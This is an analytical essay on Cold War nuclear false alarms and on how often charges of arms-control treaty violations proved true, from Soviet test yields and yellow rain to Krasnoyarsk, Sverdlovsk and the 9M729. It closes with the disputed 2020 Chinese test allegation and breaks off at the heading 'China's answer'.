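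Much of the evidence is still secret. Researchers have never had general access to the KGB's archives, and American officials have blacked out parts of the board's report, including several of the Soviet military measures. In *War Scare* (Jones and Barrass 2017), an exchange of letters, Jones points out that Britain's most comprehensive intelligence report on the episode also remains classified. Gordon Barrass, who served on the committee that produced it, answers that it would not help Jones's case.

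The State Department published Perroots's memorandum in an official history in 2021. It removed the volume from its website in 2022 and restored it in January 2025 without the pages on Able Archer, according to The Daily Beast's *State Department Deletes Records About Risk of Accidental Nuclear War*. The National Security Archive has since published copies. In the deleted pages, the department's historians wrote that the reason for the Soviet reaction "remains unclear on the basis of the available evidence".

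### General Perroots's decision

On 5 November 1983 Perroots read the intercept about East Germany and told his commander, General Billy Minter, that the Soviet activity was probably a reaction to Able Archer. Minter asked whether to raise the readiness of American aircraft in Europe. Perroots advised him to watch and wait, because he thought the evidence was too weak to justify an alert. He did not see the more worrying report about Poland until December, and later wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised had he known about it.

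If Soviet commanders were frightened, Perroots may have prevented a dangerous escalation. NATO was already simulating a high state of alert, and Gordievsky said that analysts in Moscow expected a real attack to begin from that stage. Arming American aircraft for real would have seemed to confirm that an attack was coming. Jones and colleagues favour this account, and the board called Perroots's decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". In Miles's account, Perroots simply recognised an ordinary response to a large exercise.

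The peaceful outcome does not show which account is right, because under both, peace was likely if the Americans did nothing. But Perroots's advice was sensible in either case. A Soviet alert confined to some air units was poor evidence of a coming attack, and responding to it could have created the danger the response was meant to prevent. In its reply to the memorandum, the CIA acknowledged his worry that another officer in his position might have recommended an alert.

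### False alarms with known causes

Investigators know what went wrong in some other Cold War alarms and in one later alarm. Two of these happened at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks.

| Date | Cause | Time before missiles could have struck | Check that showed the alarm was false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979, NORAD | Data simulating a Soviet attack entered the live warning system | Up to about 30 minutes | Satellite and radar stations reported no missiles |
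| 3 June 1980, NORAD | A faulty chip put false numbers of missiles into warning messages | About 10 to 30 minutes | The stations reported no missiles, and the numbers made no sense |
| 26 September 1983, Soviet Union | A satellite mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches | At most 25 minutes | The duty officer judged the alarm false, and radars later saw nothing |
| 25 January 1995, Russia | Radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket | About 10 minutes | Radar showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia |

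In 1979 the screens at NORAD and other American command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president. Officers contacted the stations that operated the satellites and radars, and within about six minutes established that there were no missiles. In June 1980 a faulty chip caused another false alarm, and some bomber crews started their engines. But the number of missiles on the screens kept changing, and different command posts saw different numbers, so officers suspected a fault. The same chip caused another false alarm three days later.

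The Soviet alarm of September 1983 was harder to check. A new satellite system showed American missiles approaching, and ground radars could not yet have detected them. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm. He later explained that the system had shown only five missiles, while he expected a real attack to involve far more. He also distrusted the system. Miles points out that the General Staff accepted his report at once, only six weeks before Able Archer, although officers who expected an attack would surely have questioned it. Torigian thinks the incident may reveal more than Able Archer about how stable the nuclear balance was, though he says its details remain controversial.

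In 1995 Norway launched a rocket carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia in advance, but the notice did not reach the radar crews, and the rocket resembled a missile launched from an American submarine. The crews tracked the rocket until they could see that it posed no threat. The next day President Boris Yeltsin said he had used, for the first time, the nuclear briefcase that connects the president with military commanders.

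### What a few minutes do to judgement

With so little time, people cannot gather much new evidence, so their decision depends heavily on what they already believed. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack but produces one false alarm a year. If the chance of an attack in a quiet year is one in a thousand, an alarm has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of being real. Now suppose the alarm comes during a crisis, when the chance of an attack that week is one in a hundred. The chance of a false alarm in any week is about one in 52, so the chance that this alarm is real rises to about 34 per cent. These figures are invented, but they suggest why an alarm like Petrov's would be much more dangerous in a crisis.

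A second, independent source of evidence helps a great deal. In three of the four cases, officers could compare the alarm with other sensors or watch the object's path before missiles could have struck, but Petrov had to make his judgment before the radars could confirm it. None of these officers had the authority to launch missiles alone, so a mistaken belief did not lead directly to an attack.

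The shooting down of the South Korean airliner shows what can happen when nobody makes an adequate check. Soviet air defence commanders believed it was a spy plane and had to act before it left their airspace, and their fighter shot it down. The KGB's head of foreign intelligence later told Erich Mielke, East Germany's minister for state security, that Soviet forces would not have fired if they had known it was a passenger plane, "but everything pointed in the other direction". On 24 November 1983 the Politburo decided that in future Soviet forces would not shoot down foreign aircraft that strayed into their airspace.

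Fear of a surprise attack can also lead states to leave themselves less time for checking. In early 1980, a Soviet missile submarine on duty had to be ready to fire within four hours of an order. By the mid-1980s, these submarines could be ready in 20 minutes. This made them less vulnerable to a first strike, but it also meant an American warning officer would see fewer preparations before a launch.

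A government that suspects a treaty violation usually has weeks or months to investigate. Even a two-week breakout, which is very short for arms control, is about 800 times as long as the 25 minutes the Soviet Union had in September 1983. A government can use that time to ask for an explanation, look for independent evidence or send inspectors, so it has much less excuse for acting on the first ambiguous sign. A fast breakout may still tempt it to strike early.

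A false missile alarm soon becomes obvious to everyone. When no missiles arrived, engineers knew their systems had failed and could look for the fault. A state falsely accused of cheating may have no comparable event that clears it.

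## How often have charges of treaty violation turned out to be true?

Nobody can say how often charges of treaty violation are true in general, but later evidence has settled, or nearly settled, several well-known ones. Of six US charges against the Soviet Union, its allies or Russia, three proved true or very probably true, and three proved false or unsupported. Governments have also missed real treaty violations by other countries, such as Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991.

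### Soviet tests and the 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union said they were observing it from 1976, although the US Senate did not approve it until 1990. Almost at once, the US Air Force centre that monitors foreign tests began reporting Soviet explosions well over the limit. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the claim. From 1981 to 1990, the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

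The estimates came from P waves, the compression waves that an explosion sends through the Earth's interior. Seismologists measured their magnitude at many stations and converted it into a yield, using a formula fitted mainly to American tests in Nevada. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) explains that hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs much of the waves' energy, while the rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan lets more of it through. The same explosion therefore looks larger in Kazakhstan. American scientists had already seen this effect when they applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton test in Alaska in 1965 and got 300 kilotons.

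Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give the Nevada formula for large explosions. With a correction *c* for the difference in geology, it becomes

$$\log_{10}Y=1.25\,(m_b-c)-4.95$$

where *Y* is the yield in kilotons and *m<sub>b</sub>* is the P-wave magnitude. The largest Soviet tests after 1976 reached a magnitude of about 6.2, for which the formula gives very different yields depending on *c*.

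| Correction *c* | Source of the correction | Estimated yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, treating Kazakhstan like Nevada | 630 kilotons |
| 0.2 | US government, from 1977 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.45 | Seismic measurements | 173 kilotons |

Evernden and Marsh reached the figure of 0.45 in two ways. They compared P waves with surface waves, which the hot rock hardly affects, and they used the travel times of P waves, because rock that weakens the waves also slows them. Even with this correction, estimates for the largest Soviet tests averaged about 175 kilotons, which could reflect slight breaches or small errors in the formula. Van der Vink and Paine note that the estimates scattered no more widely than expected if every test had kept to the limit. The two governments had agreed to tolerate one or two slight, accidental breaches a year.

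The government's figure of 0.2 came from a scientific panel that advised the Air Force. In 1977 the panel accepted the need for a correction but recommended only about half of what the data suggested, to be fairly sure of never underestimating the yield of a Soviet test. This worst-case assumption suited military planning, but officials presented the resulting yield estimates as evidence that violations were likely. In 1988 the director of the American arms control agency told Congress that the United States could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and added, "That is why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating".

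Accusers replied to the geological argument. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* called any correction an educated guess and argued that analysts could avoid the problem by comparing Soviet tests at the same site. But this shows only that one test was larger than another. To convert the comparisons into kilotons, analysts needed at least one explosion of known size in Kazakhstan.

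The treaty required both countries to exchange this information after ratification. Some senators opposed ratification because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields, and their opposition delayed the exchange of data that could have settled the dispute.

In the Joint Verification Experiment of August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each exploded a device close to the limit at their own test site and let the other measure it from nearby. The Americans favoured a method called CORRTEX, which records how fast the shock wave crushes a cable in a hole about ten metres from the device. At the Nevada test, CORRTEX gave 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent American violation. Soviet seismic stations gave 140, according to the Soviet press. American officials said the test had been within the limit. This was a fair reading of an imprecise measurement,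 but they had interpreted Soviet tests less generously.

A congressional study in 1988 found no evidence of Soviet tests above 150 kilotons, and in 1990 the government's annual report dropped the word "likely". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the joint experiment with the treaty's ratification that December. Van der Vink and Paine think officials prolonged the dispute to delay a complete test ban. Paine worked for an environmental group that wanted such a ban, but the seismic evidence does not depend on whether he was right about the officials' motives.

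### Yellow rain

In September 1981 Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, accused Soviet-backed forces in Laos and Cambodia of attacking people with trichothecenes, poisons that certain fungi produce. Such attacks would have broken the Geneva Protocol of 1925 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Refugees from the Hmong, a highland people in Laos who had fought on the American side, described aircraft spraying a yellow rain that sickened and killed villagers. They brought out leaves and bark with yellow spots, and a laboratory in Minnesota reported finding trichothecenes in some of them.

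Meselson and Perry Robinson (2008), in *The Yellow Rain Affair*, describe how this evidence was discredited. In January 1982 a British government scientist examined a sample under a microscope and found it was mostly pollen. At least 100 other samples were also mostly pollen. American officials replied that the attackers had added pollen to keep the poison in the victims' lungs, and one intelligence analyst called the result a "very clever, clever mixture". But the pollen came from local plants, and two spots on the same leaf contained different mixtures of pollen. In one sample that investigators tested, the grains were hollow, as they are after bees digest them.

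Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, went to Thailand in 1984 with two bee experts. They saw wild honeybees, flying almost too high to notice, drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more in a few minutes. Refugees who looked at bee droppings on leaves identified them as the poison. In 1976, villagers in eastern China had also mistaken a shower of bee droppings for poison from aircraft.

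Bees could explain the spots but not the deaths or the laboratory reports. An American government team in Thailand began questioning witnesses again in 1983. One man who had claimed to see attacks "with his own eyes" now said he had heard about them from others. The team investigated 36 suspected attacks in seven months and found no medical confirmation of any. An American army laboratory tested 251 environmental samples and found no trichothecenes, and British, French and Swedish laboratories found none either. The Minnesota laboratory had previously handled large amounts of the same poisons, so traces could have contaminated its samples.

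Some researchers still think the attacks happened. In *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?*, Katz and Singer reviewed more than 8,000 pages of declassified documents and concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" the use of chemical or biological weapons, though they could not make a definitive judgement. They point out that bees cannot explain similar reports from Afghanistan, and that from 1979 to 1982 the refugees' accounts matched known battles and flights more than 60 per cent of the time. This match is weak evidence of poison, because smoke, explosions and disease can also harm people near a battle.

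The two papers also disagree about the blood tests. Meselson and Perry Robinson cite a 1987 military report in which 24 of 146 controls, people who had not reported an attack, tested positive for trichothecenes. Katz and Singer say that 26 of 146 alleged victims tested positive and that all the controls tested negative. If these are the same 146 people, one paper has misdescribed them, and the blood tests are either useless as evidence or the best evidence for the charge, depending on which paper is right.

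Four national laboratories failed to confirm the poison, and nobody recovered a chemical munition from hundreds of reported attacks. Both facts weigh heavily against the charge. The CIA rejected the bee explanation, and the American government has never withdrawn the accusation.

### The tremor near Novaya Zemlya

Russia signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996. On 16 August 1997, seismic stations detected a small tremor near its nuclear test site on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. Two days later the CIA circulated an urgent alert that Russia had probably carried out a nuclear test, according to *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (Smith, 1997). American diplomats protested in Washington and Moscow. A Russian official told Bellona (1997), a Norwegian environmental group, that the tremor was natural and had occurred beneath the Kara Sea.

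The first suspicion was reasonable, because satellites had shown unusual activity at the test site and the earliest seismic analysis allowed for an explosion on land. But on 21 August the head of Norway's seismic monitoring centre faxed the Pentagon that the tremor had occurred at sea, at least 100 kilometres from the site. Sykes (1997), in *Small Earthquake Near Russian Test Site Leads to U.S. Charges of Cheating*, points out that the Pentagon had had the fax for a week when the accusation appeared in the press.

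The shape of the waves also pointed to an earthquake. Rock sliding along a fault produces stronger shear waves, relative to P waves, than an explosion does. *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty* (Richards and Kim, 1997) compared recordings from a station in Finland and found that the tremor's shear waves were stronger, relative to its P waves, than those of Soviet nuclear tests. The time between the arrival of the P waves and the shear waves was also about eight seconds longer than for a test in 1990, so the tremor must have been farther from the station than the test site was. A small aftershock followed four hours later.

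Russia also had a lawful explanation for the activity at the site. It said it was working on subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material and conventional explosives but do not start a chain reaction. The United States did two such experiments in 1997. American officials seem to have treated the activity and the tremor as signs of the same event, although they were unrelated and only happened to coincide.

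The CIA dropped the charge on 4 November, after four outside experts concluded that the tremor was "almost certainly" not nuclear. They would not say whether it was an earthquake or a conventional explosion. The Arms Control Association's *Testing the CTB Regime* called this evasive, because the location alone should have shown it was an earthquake.

Officials could also have learned from earlier false alarms. Sykes counts five small earthquakes in the area from 1986 to 1997, four of which the Defense Department had described as suspicious or hard to identify. Two of the five occurred in the middle of the Arctic winter, whereas the Soviet Union had carried out 40 of its 42 underground tests there between late July and early November.

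### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The United States discovered the Krasnoyarsk radar in the summer of 1983. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, describe its receiver building as 270 feet tall, more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and facing north-east across Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow an early-warning radar in that position, so the Soviet Union said it was for tracking objects in space. But the radar's design, position and direction were poorly suited to that task, and even critics of the Reagan administration found the explanation unconvincing.

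Soviet officials knew that the charge about the Krasnoyarsk radar was right. In a December 1986 note published by the National Security Archive, Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party official, acknowledged that the radar's orientation contradicted the treaty. In public, the Soviet government complained about American radars in Greenland and Britain and offered to stop work at Krasnoyarsk if the United States stopped work on them. In September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev promised to dismantle the radar without conditions, and a month later his foreign minister publicly admitted the violation. Dismantling began in 1990, the Los Angeles Times reported.

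The radar was certainly a breach of the treaty, but American officials also made a larger claim that the evidence did not establish. In 1985 they began saying that the radar and other activities suggested the Soviet Union might be preparing a missile defence of the whole country. An internal CIA report in June 1986 concluded that the radar's main purpose was to close the last gap in the early-warning network. Former Soviet officials later said that a lawful site in the far north would have meant expensive construction on permafrost. Some Defense Department officials, however, believed the site was ideal for directing a missile defence, and Koch and colleagues think the full Soviet reasons may never be known.

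### Sverdlovsk and the Soviet biological weapons programme

In April 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city with a military biological laboratory. In March 1980 the United States asked for an explanation and said publicly that the outbreak raised doubts about Soviet compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. This was plausible because anthrax occurs in livestock in the region and people can catch it from meat.

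Meselson, who was right to doubt the story of yellow rain, also doubted the American account of Sverdlovsk. The CIA memorandum that rejected his bee explanation mentions this and suggests that he was defending an earlier position. In 1992 he led a team to the city, where they mapped the victims' locations on 2 April 1979 and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory. Animals had died in villages farther along the same line. Contaminated meat would not explain why the deaths lined up with the wind, and Russian pathologists had kept evidence that the victims had inhaled the bacteria.

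The cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak had been an open question for 12 years when President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that military work was responsible. Katz and Singer later applied the method they had used for yellow rain to Sverdlovsk, and it correctly pointed to an accident at a weapons facility. This only modestly supports the method, since they already knew the answer.

The charge was true but greatly understated the violation. Sverdlovsk was one part of a programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in supposedly civilian institutes. Western governments learned its scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989.

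### Russia's 9M729 missile

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of having tested such a missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001. Koch and colleagues note that the negotiators thought ten years of inspections after the missiles' destruction would be enough.

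Russia at first said it did not know which missile the Americans meant. After the United States named it, Russia acknowledged the missile but gave its maximum range as 480 kilometres. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, explained the American case. Russia had fired the missile from a fixed launcher to a distance well over 500 kilometres. The treaty allowed such tests for missiles intended for ships or aircraft. Russia had then fired the same missile a shorter distance from a mobile launcher. Together, the tests showed that the missile had a forbidden range and could be launched from a mobile launcher.

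NATO's members endorsed the charge in December 2018. The next month Russia displayed the missile's canister and launcher in Moscow, but a stationary exhibit could not show the missile's range. The United States left the treaty in August 2019 without publishing the flight data, so outsiders could not check its case.

Better public evidence came from the war in Ukraine. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister confirmed that Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine. Another senior Ukrainian official said there had been 23 launches since August, and one missile reportedly flew more than 1,200 kilometres. This makes Russia's stated maximum range of 480 kilometres very hard to believe, though Russia could in principle have extended the range after the treaty ended. Russia has never admitted a violation, and it made charges of its own. One was that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could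 fire forbidden cruise missiles, which Washington denied.

### The violation nobody charged

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. During the 1980s, international inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it had declared and reported no violation. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium at sites the inspectors did not visit. One of its methods used huge electromagnets, a technique the United States had abandoned as inefficient after the Second World War. Foreign analysts did not expect anyone to revive it.

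No government had accused Iraq of building its secret plants, so Iraq did not have to give an innocent explanation for them, and a list of violators compiled in 1990 would have left Iraq out. The programme came to light only after Iraq had lost a war and inspectors had gained the right to search the country.

### Why the cases do not give a base rate

| Case | First evidence | Innocent explanation | How long it stayed open | What settled it | Result |
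|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test yields | Strong seismic signals | Different rock | About 14 years | Better calibration and joint tests | Unsupported |
| Yellow rain | Refugees' accounts, spots and laboratory reports | Bees, disease and battle injuries | Since 1981 | Nothing formally, but other laboratories found no poison | Unsupported |
| Novaya Zemlya | A tremor and activity at a test site | An earthquake and lawful experiments | 11 weeks | Location and wave patterns | False |
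| Krasnoyarsk | Images of the radar | Space tracking | 6 years | Soviet admission | True |
| Sverdlovsk | Reports of anthrax deaths | Contaminated meat | 12 years | Russian admission and a map of victims | True |
| 9M729 | Flight tests | Range under 500 km | Since 2014 | No admission, but reported use at long range | Very probably true |
| Iraq before 1991 | None that led to a charge | None needed | Missed for about a decade | Inspections after a war | Missed violation |

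The share of charges that turned out to be true depends on which cases are counted. In the table it is three out of six, but counting the other three suspicious tremors near Novaya Zemlya separately would make it three out of nine. Koch and colleagues chose four cases in which nobody disputes that violations took place, and acknowledge that this may have skewed their sample. None of Sykes's four suspicious tremors turned out to be a violation. The same accuser made all six charges in the table, each against Moscow or its allies, so they may be a poor guide to charges involving other governments.

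Even a complete list of charges would not show how common cheating is. Suppose that a share *r* of states cheat, that monitors charge a share *h* of the cheats, and that they also charge a share *f* of the innocent states. The share of charges that are true is then

$$\frac{rh}{rh+(1-r)f}$$

The number of charges and the share that prove true do not show how common cheating is. If 5 per cent of states cheat, and monitors charge 95 per cent of the cheats and 5 per cent of the innocent, they will charge 9.5 per cent of all states and be right half the time. They will also be right half the time if 50 per cent of states cheat and they charge 9.5 per cent of all states at random. To tell the two cases apart, an analyst would have to know how many violations the monitors had missed.

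Some charges also stay unresolved indefinitely. In 2019 American officials said that Russia was probably conducting nuclear tests with very low yields, which seismic stations may be unable to detect. The more recent American charge against China raises a similar problem. A guilty government can settle a case by confessing, as Moscow did twice, but an innocent one has no equally simple way to settle it. The share of true charges may therefore be higher among settled cases than among all cases.

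### What separated the true charges from the false ones

In the true cases, the innocent explanation failed when somebody could check it against physical evidence. The radar at Krasnoyarsk had the wrong design and position for tracking satellites. People fell ill in a line downwind of a laboratory, a pattern that contaminated meat would not explain. A missile said to have a range of 480 kilometres flew 1,200. The false or unsupported charges depended more on an uncertain step between the observation and the accusation, such as a formula developed for Nevada, a single laboratory's results or a hurried estimate of a tremor's location.

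New evidence strengthened the true charges, while defenders of the weak ones had to add assumptions to save them. When yellow rain samples turned out to contain pollen, defenders of the charge suggested that the pollen was a deliberate part of the weapon. When it was clear that the 1997 tremor had occurred at sea, some people suggested that Russia had planted nuclear devices in the seabed, or had set one off on land just after an earthquake that could mask it. An analyst could notice such added assumptions while a dispute is still going on.

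Independent experts also tended to find fault with the weak charges. British and Norwegian seismologists had not suspected a nuclear test in 1997, and other governments' laboratories could not find the alleged poison in yellow rain. But some independent experts were wrong about Sverdlovsk before they could visit the city.

The accused government's denial did not help distinguish true charges from false ones, because Moscow at first denied all six. The accuser's confidence did not help either, since American officials pressed the yellow rain charge as firmly as the Krasnoyarsk one. Six cases are too few to derive a rule from these differences, especially when the outcomes are already known. Checking the innocent explanation also requires the right evidence. A satellite could provide it within months at Krasnoyarsk, but at Sverdlovsk it was unavailable until after the Soviet Union collapsed.

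## Did China secretly test a nuclear device in 2020?

The United States says China did, but China denies it, and the public evidence is not enough to settle the matter. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Other officials later said the test took place near Lop Nor, China's nuclear test site in the north-west.

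### What American officials alleged

DiNanno (2026) said in *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State for Arms Control* that the Chinese army had hidden its tests because it knew they broke China's commitments. He also accused China of "preparing for tests with designated yields in the hundreds of tons" of TNT equivalent. He did not say that China had already set off explosions of that size, though listeners could easily have taken him to mean it. The test ban does not forbid preparations.

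DiNanno's accusation went further than earlier ones. In 2019, the State Department said that China "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" in 2018, but it did not call this a violation. DiNanno was the first American official to accuse China directly of violating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, according to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026).

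Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave details on 17 February in a talk transcribed in Hudson Institute's *Christopher Yeaw on the End of the New START Treaty* (2026). He said a seismic station at Makanchi, Kazakhstan, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 at 09:18 UTC. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. He said it did not look like an earthquake or a mining blast, in which engineers fire charges in sequence. He thought the recording made it "pretty obvious" that the explosion was nuclear, but said nobody could use it to work out the explosion's size.

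The second claim goes beyond what a seismometer can show. A seismologist may be able to tell an explosion from an earthquake, but a small nuclear explosion and a chemical explosion of the same strength shake the ground similarly. Christopher Wright, an independent nuclear analyst quoted in Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026), thought that a few tons of chemical explosive could have produced the signal. He added that nothing published about the signal pointed uniquely to an explosion, a nuclear device or the Chinese test site.

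### What the instruments recorded

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide monitoring network that includes the Makanchi station. On the day of DiNanno's speech, CTBTO head Robert Floyd said the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 (Floyd, 2026, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). On 17 February, after Yeaw had given the exact time, Floyd reported that the network had recorded two very small events then, 12 seconds apart. The network can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tons or more, and these events were far below that level, so he said its data alone could not establish their cause.

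The two statements are compatible, since a signal too weak to classify does not count as "consistent with" a test. But in October 2025 Floyd had said the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet". Yeaw fairly pointed out that the organisation had since made more modest claims.

The network's estimated locations for the two events are almost 60 kilometres apart, and *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (JIIA, 2026), from a Japanese research institute, puts both more than 100 kilometres from the test site. Locations for such weak events can be badly wrong, so these estimates do not clear China, but they make it hard to support the claim in Rombach's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026) that the event was beneath the test site. Rombach, who works at a German research institute, also suggests that the second signal came from the roof of an underground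 chamber collapsing after an explosion. A collapse would have happened in the same place as the explosion, so this explanation works only if at least one of the estimated locations is wrong by tens of kilometres. The signals could also have come from two small earthquakes 12 seconds apart.

NORSAR, the Norwegian centre whose seismologists helped refute the Novaya Zemlya charge in 1997, found its own evidence of a small event at 09:18. The event's P waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as is usual in an explosion. But the signal was weak and only one good station recorded it, so an earthquake could have produced the same signal. Ben Dando, who leads this work at NORSAR, said in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* that the centre could neither confirm the charge nor rule it out.

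As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that before looking at the waves, a seismologist gives the event an 80 per cent chance of being an earthquake, 18 per cent a chemical explosion and 2 per cent a nuclear test. Suppose also that 80 per cent of explosions of either kind produce the observed wave pattern at a single station, and 20 per cent of earthquakes do. Seeing the pattern then raises the chance of an explosion from 20 to 50 per cent, but the chance of a nuclear test only from 2 to 5 per cent.

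Small events are also common in the region. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) searched the network's recordings for signals resembling those of known events, a method that can find much weaker events. He did not yet know the time of the alleged test, so he covered three days and an area about 750 kilometres across. The search produced 30 possible events, 12 of them on 22 June, though no analyst had checked them. Twenty of the 30 occurred between 06:00 and 15:00, and Kitov took this as a sign that most came from mining and other industry. If his times are in UTC, as the network's are, the alleged test fell within those hours.

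American officials have not said how they arrived at the date, and the signal's value as evidence depends on this. If secret intelligence had told them that China planned a test for 09:18 on 22 June, a signal at that minute would be impressive confirmation. If they knew only the day, it would be much weaker confirmation, because they could expect to find some small event in the region on almost any day. If they began with the signal and looked for an explanation, its timing confirms nothing.

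Satellite photographs provide little evidence either way. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared pictures of the northern tunnels at Lop Nor from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They point out that China could have used another part of the site or left no visible trace. Since 2020 China has dug new tunnels and shafts there. One imagery analyst told *Science* that two of the shafts were "most likely" for nuclear explosions, but Rombach notes similar construction at the American and Russian test sites.

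### How a cavity muffles an explosion

DiNanno said that China had used decoupling to hide its tests. In an ordinary underground test, engineers pack the device tightly into rock, so the blast crushes the surrounding rock and sends out strong seismic waves. In a decoupled test, they place the device in a large cavity, where much of the energy goes into heating and compressing the air. This lowers the pressure on the cavity walls, so the seismic waves are much weaker. The United States and the Soviet Union both used this technique successfully in salt during the Cold War.

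If *Y<sub>a</sub>* is the yield that the seismic waves suggest and *D* is the factor by which the cavity weakens them, the true yield is

$$Y=D\times Y_a$$

According to Rombach, the State Department estimates that the 2020 event was equivalent to 10 tons of TNT if the explosion was not decoupled. The estimated yield depends on assumptions about the cavity.

| Assumed setting | Factor *D* | True yield |
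|---|---|---|
| Device packed tightly into rock | 1 | 10 tons |
| Long tunnel | 5 to 10 | 50 to 100 tons |
| Large cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 | 200 to 400 tons |
| Large cavity in salt, the best result on record | 70 | 700 tons |

The factor for tunnels comes from chemical explosions that Kitov cites, and the factors for large cavities come from a 2012 report by the American National Academies of Sciences, which Liang summarises. Rodgers and Bermudez think Lop Nor suits decoupling because it lies in a dry salt lake, but Liang says China's earlier tests there were in granite and other rock, where decoupling works less well.

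Decoupling is difficult to do in secret. Kitov estimates that a one-kiloton explosion needs a cavity about 20 metres in radius. The volume required is proportional to the yield, so an explosion of 200 to 400 tons would need a cavity 12 to 15 metres in radius, and workers would have to remove 7,000 to 13,000 cubic metres of rock. In hard rock, radioactive gas might also leak to the surface through cracks and reveal the test.

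Because decoupling can make a large explosion look like a small one, a weak signal is consistent with a hidden test, but also with a quarry blast, a minor earthquake or a lawful experiment with chemical explosives. The absence of a strong signal is good evidence that China did not set off a large, tightly packed device that day, but it provides very little evidence about a small or muffled one. Li Song, China's ambassador in Vienna, ignored this when he said, in remarks published by the Chinese Foreign Ministry, that Floyd's first statement "fully demonstrates" that the charge was groundless.

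Rombach makes the opposite mistake. He assumes that the explosion was decoupled, calculates a true yield of 200 to 400 tons, and then says that a yield that large "strongly suggests" a nuclear explosion, because lawful chemical experiments are smaller. But the only reason to assume decoupling is the suspicion that China was hiding a nuclear test. Without that assumption, the signal suggests about 10 tons, which chemical explosives could easily produce. Rombach does acknowledge that the evidence is inconclusive.

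### What does the test ban forbid?

The treaty is not in force because it still lacks ratification by nine of the 44 states whose ratification it requires, including China and the United States, which both signed it in 1996. Under the law of treaties, a state that has signed a treaty should not undermine its purpose. Both governments have also declared moratoria on testing, which are political promises. If China carried out a test, it may therefore have broken a commitment, but other states cannot demand the short-notice inspection that the treaty would allow once in force.

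The treaty bans "any" nuclear explosion but doesn't say how small a release of energy counts as one. The United States has long favoured a "zero-yield" reading, which forbids any experiment that starts a self-sustaining chain reaction, in which each generation of splitting atoms sets off at least as many more. Under this reading, subcritical experiments are lawful because they stay below that threshold, and the United States has done 34 since 1992. Hydronuclear experiments go slightly above the threshold but may release very little energy.

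Experts disagree about how far other governments accept this reading. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Daryl Kimball, the association's director, says all five nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty understand the ban this way. Rodgers and Bermudez say there is no agreed definition and the exact line is technically hard to draw. Both views could be right, since governments may agree on the principle but judge a borderline experiment differently.

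A nuclear yield of 10 tons or more would be a test on any serious reading, so the dispute about definitions would not excuse it. The dispute matters more if the nuclear yield was tiny and chemical explosives caused most of the shaking. When NPR's reporter asked Yeaw for a range of yields and whether this might have been a hydronuclear experiment, he gave no range and replied that "yield-producing" meant any explosion with a chain reaction. His charge therefore covers both a weapon test of several hundred tons and a safety experiment that barely met that definition, though their military significance would be very different.

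China could have had reasons for either. It had carried out only 45 tests by 1996, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States. It is now expanding its arsenal and may want smaller warheads. Rodgers and Bermudez also suggest that a safety experiment could have gone wrong. An American one in 1957 unexpectedly produced a yield of 500 tons. These motives make a secret test more plausible, but they don't make the signal from Makanchi stronger evidence of one.

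### China's answer

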